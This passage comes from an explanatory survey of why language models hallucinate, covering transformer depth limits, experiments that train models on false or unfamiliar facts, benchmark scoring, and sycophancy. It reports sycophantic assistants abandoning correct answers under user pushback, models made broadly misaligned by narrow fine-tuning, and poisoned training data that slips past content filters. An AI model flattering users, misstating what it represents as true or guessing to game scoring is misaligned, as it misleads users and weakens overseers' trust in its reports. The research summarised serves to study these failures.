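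In a layer, each attention head takes a weighted average of information from the prompt. The weights depend on the token at the position where the answer has to appear, here "John", and on the tokens in the lists. Since no earlier step has identified Helen as John's mother, the head cannot give extra weight to her profession. It has to summarise the whole list of professions in a way that would work for any mother. Each head's summary consists of $d$ numbers plus one for the total weight, each with $p$ bits, so $H$ heads produce $H(d+1)p$ bits. Peng and colleagues let each of the $n$ mothers have any of $n$ professions, so a full description of the list takes $n\log_2 n$ bits. If the combined summary is shorter than that, some different lists produce the same summary, and the layer gives the same answer for them even if Helen's profession differs.

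If the lists are random, the probability of a wrong answer is at least

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 - \frac{H(d+1)p}{n\log_2 n}\right).$$

For example, a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass on 66,048 bits. The limit takes effect at about 5,300 people. With 20,000 people, the layer must be wrong at least 26% of the time.

Real models have many layers, and a later layer can look up Helen once an earlier one has found her. Peng and colleagues also point out that their proof barely uses the first lookup. It applies equally to a long list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. Real models routinely handle such lookups, so the single-layer limit is weak evidence about what they can do. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for one layer of a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer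 that reads text while updating a fixed-size summary.

### More layers and written steps

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend the result to any fixed number of layers $L$. Their task is a chain of $L$ lookups, each of which needs the result of the one before. The prompt gives the lists in the reverse of the order in which they are needed. Since a token can draw only on earlier tokens, the entries for a later lookup cannot use the result of an earlier one. A transformer with $L$ layers fails at this task if

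$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $n$ is now the length of the prompt. One more layer is enough to solve it with a small network. So is a single layer that writes out $L$ intermediate results.

This was the first such limit for several layers that didn't rest on an unproven conjecture, but it is extremely weak for networks of realistic size. For layers like the one in the example above, $Hdp$ is 65,536, and the two-layer version of the theorem applies only to prompts of more than $10^{1233}$ tokens, so it doesn't predict an error on any prompt that a person could write. Real failures may well start at much shorter lengths, because proofs of this type tend to overestimate what a network can do.

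Other results apply to transformers of any fixed depth. Peng and colleagues observe that a computer can reproduce a transformer's calculation with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. For a million tokens, the logarithm is about 20, and 20 bits are just enough to record one position in the prompt, so the memory needed is equivalent to storing a fixed number of positions. Many tasks seem to need more. Suppose a prompt contains a long list of one-way flights and asks whether someone can get from Oslo to Lima with any number of changes. If a widely accepted conjecture about memory is true, no transformer of fixed depth can answer all such questions directly. A related conjecture implies that no such transformer can directly work out the output of every large logic circuit.

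These results apply only above some unknown size, which could be far beyond any real prompt. For example, Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers could not determine whether a phrase of unlimited length contains an even number of negations. Peng and colleagues note that other researchers have since found transformers that do this reliably at all practical lengths. But they also cite experiments from 2023 in which models' performance on multiplication and logic puzzles fell rapidly as the number of steps increased.

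A chain of thought relaxes the limit on depth. Once the model has written "John's mother is Helen", the next pass through the layers can look up Helen's profession. As Chen and colleagues recount, earlier work proved that a transformer with enough written steps can simulate any algorithm that runs in polynomial time. That result shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. The model may also need many steps. Peng and colleagues prove that when a single layer has to apply the same function repeatedly, the number of written steps it needs grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$.

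### Counting letters

A language model receives text as tokens instead of letters. DEEPSEEK is split into D, EEP, SEE and K, so to count its Ds the network must have learned which letters each token contains. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the word has and told it to give just the number if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed similarly, with answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes a chain of thought before answering, spelled out the word, checked each letter and correctly answered 1.

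R1's success suggests that tokens make counting harder but not impossible. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, V3 had probably also learned how the tokens are spelled but could not combine this information before producing its first token. The prompt made the task harder for V3 by asking for just the number, which left no room for written steps. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of R1's training from the effect of writing out steps.

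Kalai and colleagues call letter counting a "poor model" error. The statement is not arbitrary, since a rule determines the answer, but either this type of model cannot represent the rule or the particular model has not learned it well. Their reduction from writing statements to classifying them gives a bound for this case too. Let $\text{opt}$ be the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type could achieve on the "is it valid?" test. For multiple-choice questions with $C$ options, one correct answer and no way to abstain,

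$$\text{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}.$$

The paper's example is the trigram model, which was dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model assigns the same probabilities to both. If it gives "her mind" a probability of 70%, it will be wrong 30% of the time about her and 70% of the time about him, an average of one half. Any other probability gives the same average. The formula also gives one half, since $C = 2$ and $\text{opt} = 1/2$.

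Unlike the bounds for birthdays, this one has no $\delta$ term, so miscalibration cannot reduce the error rate. More training text cannot reduce it either. The model needs to read more words at a time, as a transformer does. Kalai and colleagues do not calculate $\text{opt}$ for a transformer counting letters, so the bound explains how V3's error could arise but does not predict its size.

### Facts learned in one direction

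Kalai and colleagues also list the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2024, among the causes of hallucination that other researchers have identified. A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to produce "B is A". If the training text says "The mayor of Ashby is Ruth Calder", always in that order, the cross-entropy loss trains the network to predict her name after "The mayor of Ashby is" but not to predict "Ashby" after "Ruth Calder is the mayor of", although both sentences state the same fact.

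This is a failure of learning, and no theorem shows that a transformer can't store both directions. If the sentence is in the prompt, attention can retrieve it from either name. Including both orders in the training text should also help, at least for the facts written both ways.

The reversal curse makes honesty harder to test. Suppose a tester asks a model who the mayor of Ashby is and gets the right answer, Ruth Calder, then asks which town Ruth Calder runs and gets a wrong answer. The model may be unable to retrieve the town from her name, so the second answer may not be a lie even though it contradicts the first. To call it a lie, the tester would need evidence that the model represented the right answer when it gave the wrong one.

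### Errors that later tokens build on

Peng and colleagues point out that generation has to continue even when no token is clearly the best. If the software picks a wrong one, that token becomes part of the model's input and can lead to further mistakes, which can result in a hallucination.

Suppose someone asks whether 3,599 is prime and tells the model to begin with yes or no. The number isn't prime, because 59 × 61 = 3,599. A network that cannot find these factors in a single pass has to guess. If it starts with "Yes", it will most likely go on to argue that the number is prime, because people who write "Yes" seldom then argue against it. The model may then produce false reasons that it would reject if asked about them separately.

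If each of 100 steps were correct with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the whole chain would be correct only 37% of the time. But the steps in a model's answer are not independent, and a model can sometimes correct a mistake, so long answers are not bound to go wrong. Kalai and colleagues also warn against blaming hallucination on word-by-word prediction, because any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as a series of next-word predictions, and people also produce one word at a time. They add that this argument does not account for computation. A perfect predictor asked whether 3,599 is prime would begin with "No", but it would have to factor the number before producing that first word.

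### Reasoning models with tools

By 2026, leading assistants could write long chains of thought, run code and search the web. The limits on depth still apply to each pass through the network, including the pass that determines whether to use a tool, but they no longer limit the final answer in the same way. A line of code can count the letters in DEEPSEEK or factor 3,599, and a web search for Ruth Calder could show which town she runs.

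Tools also weaken the diagonal argument. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem about training procedures doesn't apply to a model with access to a database or a calculator, because the model gets information about the truth from outside its training examples. Shi and colleagues go further, claiming that retrieval offers an "absolute escape". Their proof treats the source as an oracle and defines the truth as whatever the oracle returns, so a model that copies its answers never hallucinates by definition. Real sources can be wrong, however, and assistants still make errors when they search the web.

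A model connected to a code interpreter is still a program, so the limits on all computable systems still apply. It cannot solve the halting problem, and if it never errs, it must abstain on some statements that can be proved or disproved in arithmetic. Faster code makes larger problems feasible but doesn't remove exponential growth. Errors can also still accumulate, since a longer chain of thought creates more opportunities to make mistakes as well as to correct them. None of the theorems determines which effect is larger.

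### Reporting that an answer is out of reach

All the limits so far concern accuracy or coverage. None of them forces a model to be dishonest, because a model that cannot work something out could answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, for example, count that answer as a valid reply to a request to decrypt a message. The limits explain why V3 miscounted the Ds, but not why it gave a number in all ten trials when the prompt's instructions were to give one only if it knew.

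Nothing in the transformer's design makes it report such a failure. Its token probabilities always add up to one, however poor the calculation behind them, and it has no separate output for "no answer". As with any other text, the model produces "I don't know" only if training has made those tokens likely enough in that situation.

A low probability is an ambiguous warning, because it can mean that the model is unsure of a fact or only that there are several good ways to phrase it. A high probability can also be misleading. When two lists of professions produce the same summary, the layer gives the same answer with the same probability whichever list is in the prompt, so its output cannot show that it has confused them.

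Still, recognising that a task is too hard can be much easier than doing it. The limit on combining two facts depends on the length of the lists, which a network could estimate. A model could therefore learn to decline when the lists are too long, or to spell out a word before counting its letters. The theorems do not rule this out. Whether a model learns to do it depends on its training and on whether the network contains usable signals of what information it has learned.

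*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proposes a theorem that concerns honesty because it deals with confidence. Karpowicz treats the parts of a network as competing sources of partial knowledge. He argues that, under certain conditions, no way of combining them can at once report their knowledge truthfully, add no confidence, keep every relevant part involved and give the best answer. To see how combining them can add confidence, suppose two parts each favour Canberra over Sydney by 60% to 40%. Transformers add up such scores, which multiplies the odds, so the combined probability of Canberra is 69%.

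If the two parts' 60% figures came from independent evidence, and neither city was favoured beforehand, 69% is correct. If both figures came from the same evidence, 69% is too high. Karpowicz acknowledges that the size of the gap depends on how one divides the network, and that excess confidence doesn't make an answer false. His theorem therefore doesn't show that a model must misstate its confidence.

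He also argues that, in the worst case, no signal inside a model can certify that a statement is true, because the facts lie outside the model. A program can sometimes check whether an answer follows from a supplied document, but if the document wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" will pass the check.

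## Experiments that change the training data

The theorems about singletons describe idealised facts and learners. Experiments that vary the training text can test what real networks do.

### Falsehoods in the text

Lin, Hilton and Evans designed the benchmark *TruthfulQA* (2021) to measure imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model learns from human writing, such as popular misconceptions. The large models of the time answered its questions much less truthfully than people did. Lin and colleagues thought making models larger was unlikely to help, which makes sense if a better text predictor also predicts misconceptions better. But a benchmark tests finished models, so it cannot show that the training text caused a particular wrong answer.

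In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-established facts. In a chosen share of this text, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille for the capital of France. The models favoured the wrong answer in 5–9% of cases when 10% of the text was false, in 27–33% when 50% was false, and in more than 55% when at least 90% was false. Roughly 25–35% of responses matched neither answer throughout, so the false text mostly turned right answers into wrong ones and did not make the models less decisive.

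At 50% false text, the right answer still had a small lead, probably because the models had learned it in their original pretraining. The experiment trained the models only on text about these 52 facts, so the percentages don't show how many false documents, scattered through an ordinary training set, it would take to change an answer.

A model can also use a false fact without stating it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 sentences for each country they had chosen. Control models read the same number of true sentences. Tian and Rizoiu then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the true and the false capital, and used its answers in a guessing game. The game has a board of eight cities. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the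 capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. Four of the eight models show the range of results:

| Model | Favours the false capital when asked directly | Game picks the false capital (true → false training) | Game picks the true capital (true → false training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
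| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

The false sentences almost completely changed how the models finished a sentence about a capital, but had much less effect on their answers to other questions about it. This makes it hard to say whether a model that answers Berlin is honest. Its direct answer suggests that it represents Berlin as the capital, while most of its yes-or-no answers suggest Paris.

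Qwen2.5-0.5B could also answer a direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision in a game. After training on 500 false sentences per country, it still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. These 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the false training changed a right choice to the false capital. In these cases, the false sentences had made the two capitals almost equally probable, though the true one remained ahead.

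Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. A Qwen3.5 model given 100 passages from these posts produced 36 accounts of the fires, 15 of which claimed there had been arson arrests. When the model was given neutral text instead, one of 36 accounts did. Only seven of the 15 false accounts gave the figure of 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

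Tian and Rizoiu describe a medical experiment in which Alber and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on poisoned text with matched unpoisoned models. Reviewers judged the harm in passages written by the models without knowing which model had written each one. Reviewers can catch a false story this way that a list of factual questions would miss.

Correcting the posts before training worked fairly well, and the model then claimed arson arrests in three of 36 accounts. But a partial correction can fail. When Tian and Rizoiu changed the number to the correct 24 but left the words "arrests for arson", seven of 12 responses still made the false claim. None did when they kept 183 but described the charges correctly.

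Repairing a model that has already learned a falsehood is harder. Further training on text that didn't mention the chosen countries did not remove the false capitals, and in one set of runs the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true sentences restored the direct answers, and the models favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But when the earlier training had replaced true sentences with false ones, the corrected models won only 10.8% of games. Random choice would win 12.5%, and control models with the same extra training won 88.4%. When the false sentences had instead appeared alongside true ones, the corrected models won 82.7% of games.

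### Rare facts and invented biographies

Kalai and Vempala predict that models trained on entirely true text will hallucinate more if more of its facts are singletons. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this first on bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. Miao and Kearns trained every model on 10,000 statements but varied how often the statements repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

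The theorem's minimum hallucination rate is roughly the singleton rate minus miscalibration, so a hallucination rate of 50% is possible at a singleton rate of 100% only if miscalibration is about 50% or more. Miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate, but Miao and Kearns did not test the inequality strictly, because the exact relationship varied with the type of model and the data. Their result supports the direction of the prediction more than its size. Bigram models also make errors because they choose the film based only on the co-star, so they can place an actor in a film that the co-star made with someone else.

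Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older transformers, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each gave a person's name, birth date, hometown, college, degree subject, job and employer. Because the people were invented, the researchers knew every true fact about them, and the models couldn't have read about them before. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons hallucinated less and learned the facts sooner. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) had likewise found that models learn to recall facts faster when some appear far more often than others.

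If the number of documents is fixed, more repetition means fewer people to learn about. The models with few singletons therefore had an easier task as well as more practice, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The theorem also implies that a model can hallucinate less by being miscalibrated. To test this, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each after T5-Small had completed two-thirds of its training. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. A likely reason is that the model writes more often about the people in the repeated biographies, whose details it has learned well. If 500 of 10,000 biographies appear ten times and the rest appear once, those 500 make up about a third of the examples.

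But the model had learned nothing new about anyone else. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies the model generated freely, and measured accuracy separately by asking for particular facts, such as a named person's birthday. After the repetition began, accuracy stayed roughly level, while a model trained without the repetition continued to improve slowly. The 40% reduction in hallucination would therefore not have helped someone asking about a particular person.

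Repeating examples late in training made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more, while repeating them at the start reduced their hallucination by 8–10%. For T5, early repetition didn't change the final hallucination rate. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models. Current assistants are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5 because, like GPT-2, they predict each token only from earlier ones. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to how repetition would affect them.

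### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers often fine-tune a model on new facts, such as details of a company's products or procedures. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that a model hallucinated more when a larger share of its fine-tuning data consisted of facts that were new to it. This can happen even when every example is true, so checking the data for errors would not prevent it.

Kang and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation, which *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises. When a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. For example, one training example might ask when Ruth Calder, the mayor of Ashby, was born, and give the answer 3 May 1961. A model that has never read about her can learn this date, but it can also learn, more generally, to reply with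 a specific date when it doesn't recognise a name. That habit lowers the loss on every such example, but it also leads the model to invent dates for other people it doesn't recognise. The habit can form without any reward for guessing, although such rewards could strengthen it.

The same 2025 paper also describes work in which models that had learned a new fact gave its answer a higher probability in contexts where it was irrelevant. A model might therefore give 3 May 1961 as the birthday of a different mayor, even though it has learned Ruth Calder's correctly. This mechanism is different from the imitation of unfamiliar examples, and both could operate at once.

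To study such effects, researchers must first find out what a model knows. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) asks the model each question 20 times, each time with three randomly chosen worked examples in the prompt, and sorts the facts by the results. This sorting applies only to the model tested, so the same fine-tuning data could be harmless for a model that already knows the facts and harmful for one that doesn't.

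The fine-tuning may not even teach the new facts well. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Llama-2 on questions and answers containing new information. The model succeeded mainly on the test questions most similar to its training questions.

One remedy is to fine-tune only on facts the model has already learned. This avoids the side effect but teaches the model nothing new, so developers would have to supply new facts another way, such as by putting documents in the prompt. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* proposes self-distillation instead. This method saves a copy of the model after one pass through the data, then continues training with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions. The aim is for the model to learn the new facts with less disturbance to its other answers.

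Kang and colleagues' explanation also suggests relabelling the training data. If a model imitates the answers to unfamiliar training questions, those answers should be "I don't know", much like the apologies that Yang and colleagues used. Relabelling teaches the model when to abstain, but it doesn't supply missing facts such as when Ruth Calder was born, and it can also make the model decline questions it could answer.

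### Wrong answers and wider dishonesty

Training can also contradict facts a model has already learned. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure computer code, could make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Later researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Few developers would knowingly train on such data, so it was unclear whether the effect mattered for ordinary training.

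Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, replaced the harmful examples with harmless wrong answers to questions on mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. For a sample question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the mildest wrong answer was Madrid and the most extreme was that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately, then asked it unrelated questions.

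With the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of its answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful or contrary to what people want. With the most extreme errors, more than 60% were. Models trained on correct answers served as controls, and the fine-tuned models kept most of their general abilities. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had found the training answers less credible.

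The fine-tuned models may also have been lying about the subjects they had trained on. When they answered freely, they gave wrong answers like those in the training data. But when Villegas-Suarez and colleagues listed a right and a wrong answer, the models still gave the right one a higher probability, which suggests they still represented it as true. The evidence conflicts, however, because a probe trained to detect truth had increasing difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones as the training answers became more extreme.

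Extreme errors are less credible than mild ones, but they may also teach a model different behaviour. A model trained to place the Eiffel Tower in the sea might learn to be absurd or to sabotage its answers, and do the same on other questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues reduced this problem in a second experiment, which used 12 facts about current events. For each fact, they trained one model on answers written by a model instructed to assert a false version and never admit that it was false. They trained another on answers that described a world in which the false version was true. The training data did not include the instructions.

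Both sets of answers taught the same false facts, but for 11 of the 12 facts the bare assertions caused more misalignment than the coherent stories. Models trained on bare assertions were also more misaligned if a probe indicated that they still represented the true version (a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another). These results fit the idea that the conflict between what a model represents and what it is trained to say causes the misalignment. They don't prove it, because the two kinds of answer also differ in wording, and the coherent stories caused less misalignment even when the probe gave the same reading.

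A misaligned answer is not necessarily a lie, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures misalignment and honesty separately. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on the MASK honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. The narrow training made the model less honest, but the original model already failed the honesty test in over 40% of cases.

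Filtering the fine-tuning data would not reliably prevent the problem. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran two content filters over their false news facts, and neither flagged more than 2.2% of any set. The same filters flagged 76–99% of overtly harmful medical and financial advice. A method that examined the model's internal response to the data detected the falsehoods, but its readings were similar for the bare assertions and the coherent stories, so it could not predict which would do more harm.

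The coherent stories reduced misalignment but also made the model more likely to accept the falsehood, which is the loophole Evans and colleagues described. The same method could be useful when the new fact is true. For example, a developer who wants to teach a model about a new prime minister might do better to include reports of the election and its consequences than to repeat the name.

Cleaning the pretraining text did not protect models either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models pretrained on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Some behaved much better than others at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations.

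Other fixes can hide the problem. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report that Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tried mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it without that instruction. The resulting models passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data.

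### From small models to frontier models

Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than 10 billion parameters, the largest has 70 billion, and none was among the most capable models of 2026, often called frontier models. The experiments can still show that a change in the data causes a change in behaviour if the controls are good enough. For example, Qwen3.5-9B lost 4.39 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on false capitals. A version trained on true capitals lost nearly as much, and the difference of 0.31 points was small enough to be due to chance. Without that control, Tian and Rizoiu might have blamed the falsehoods for the loss, which almost any extra training would have caused.

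Some effects also recur across many models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, though researchers still disagree about why it spreads so widely. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues repeated their experiment on wrong answers with a smaller Qwen model and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Recurrence across models makes it more plausible that a frontier model would be vulnerable to the same kind of training.

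The size of an effect is much harder to generalise from one model to another. In the guessing game, the effect of false training did not shrink consistently with model size. It raised the share of false choices by 14.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 10.3 points for Gemma-2-9B. Late repetition of biographies had opposite effects on T5 and GPT-2.

The experiments also train models on a high concentration of false or unfamiliar facts, usually after pretraining. In a frontier model's training data, a false claim is more likely to be scattered among trillions of other tokens, and the model then goes through long post-training. Outside researchers can't count the singletons (facts that appear only once) in that data because developers rarely publish it. Even a developer counting them would have to decide when two differently worded sentences state the same fact.

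The corrected models won only 10.8% of their games, which shows that training on the truth does not always undo the effects of a falsehood. That counterexample holds whatever the models' size, but a repair that works on a small model does not show that the repair works in general. Developers would need to test it again on the model they intend to release.

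## Experiments that change the reward

A model can learn in post-training to admit ignorance, but the usual way of scoring answers discourages it. Under binary grading, a correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is 30% sure of an answer therefore scores 0.3 on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Even a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule, whatever the model believes, because at least one of the possible answers must have some chance of being right.

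A penalty for errors can reverse the incentive. Suppose that an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. If a model's answer is right with probability $c$, its average score is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, an error costs 3 points (the preprint of the paper misprints this as 2). The 30% guess then scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should abstain unless it is more than 75% sure. Giving 0.75 of a point for abstaining and nothing for errors would have the same effect. The idea is much older than language models: C. K. Chow worked out this kind of rule in 1970 for recognition systems that could reject an unclear input.

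### What benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. The last column below shows what the models would have scored if they had lost one point for each error.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.16 | −0.05 |
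| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.21 | −0.56 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer o4-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Most well-known benchmarks would favour the same choice. Kalai and colleagues examined ten from four popular leaderboards, and nine give essentially no credit for abstaining. SWE-bench, for example, which tests software repair, scores a faulty repair the same as an admission of uncertainty. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations can score 5 or 6.

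Ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for their prominence. They are also tests, which may differ from the rewards developers use in training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests matter anyway because developers use the scores to choose their data, algorithms and models. That is plausible, but they don't measure how strong this influence is. It can't be overwhelming, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy.

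### Stating the penalty in the question

The right penalty depends on how someone will use the answer. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for a lift's capacity. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which add the scoring rule to the question, as many human exams do. If errors lose no points, the model is expected to guess, so its answer doesn't imply confidence. If an error loses nine points, a good model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Researchers call a model behaviourally calibrated if its abstentions follow the stated threshold.

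GPT-5-mini did adjust to the rule. When the SimpleQA questions stated that errors carried no penalty, it declined only 1.5% of them and answered 21.8% correctly, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first test was therefore due to abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice, gives the first answer if the two agree, and otherwise abstains. The table shows the average score without and with this check.

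| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On the ordinary test, the check lowered every model's score, although it reduced errors. When the rule was stated, every model scored higher with the check than without it. In the middle column, however, the question included an instruction never to abstain, so the model used its two attempts to choose the better answer. The small gains there show that a second attempt helps, not that models can now abstain without losing accuracy.

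The check also raised GPT-5's score, from 0.05 to 0.28, when the researchers deducted a point per error without telling the models. Even without the check, telling GPT-5 about the penalty raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18, because it could take the rule into account.

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. To follow a stated threshold, a model also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of its own chance of being right.

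This experiment changed the instructions given to already trained models, so it doesn't show what training with open rubrics would do. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. A model that behaves well when the question includes a penalty might still guess when a user asks for someone's birthday without mentioning one.

### Raters who prefer agreement

Human raters can penalise a wrong answer only if they notice the error, and they may prefer an answer that matches their own opinion. The result is sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested: two versions of Claude, two of GPT, and Llama 2. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often abandoned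 correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

In another test, the user asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. Sharma and colleagues used only poems that the assistants could attribute correctly when asked directly, yet the assistants frequently repeated the user's mistake without correcting it. This is closer to dishonesty than an ordinary error is, because the assistants could have supplied the right name.

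To find out whether raters had encouraged this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic they were. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best, and raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

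In the next experiment, the researchers changed the reward. They generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest with the reward model used to train Claude 2. They then repeated the selection with the same reward model, but began its input with a conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers. With this addition, the model selected truthful answers more often, so the original had sometimes scored sycophantic answers above truthful ones. But when the researchers optimised more strongly for the original reward, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

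These findings led many researchers to blame human feedback for sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most of the evidence was observational. A model may be more sycophantic after RLHF because of the reward, the optimisation algorithm, or the combination of the two, and earlier studies did not separate these causes.

Users are also often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, first judged whether each user's claim was valid. They then took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the less agreeable one. The table gives this gap in percentage points for HH-RLHF and two newer preference datasets.

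| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and in all three datasets the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference was for agreeing with valid claims, which is appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, however, members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and they strongly preferred agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. The raters for Community Alignment, who came from five countries and took part in a study of differing values, slightly preferred disagreement. How developers collect preferences therefore seems to matter a great deal.

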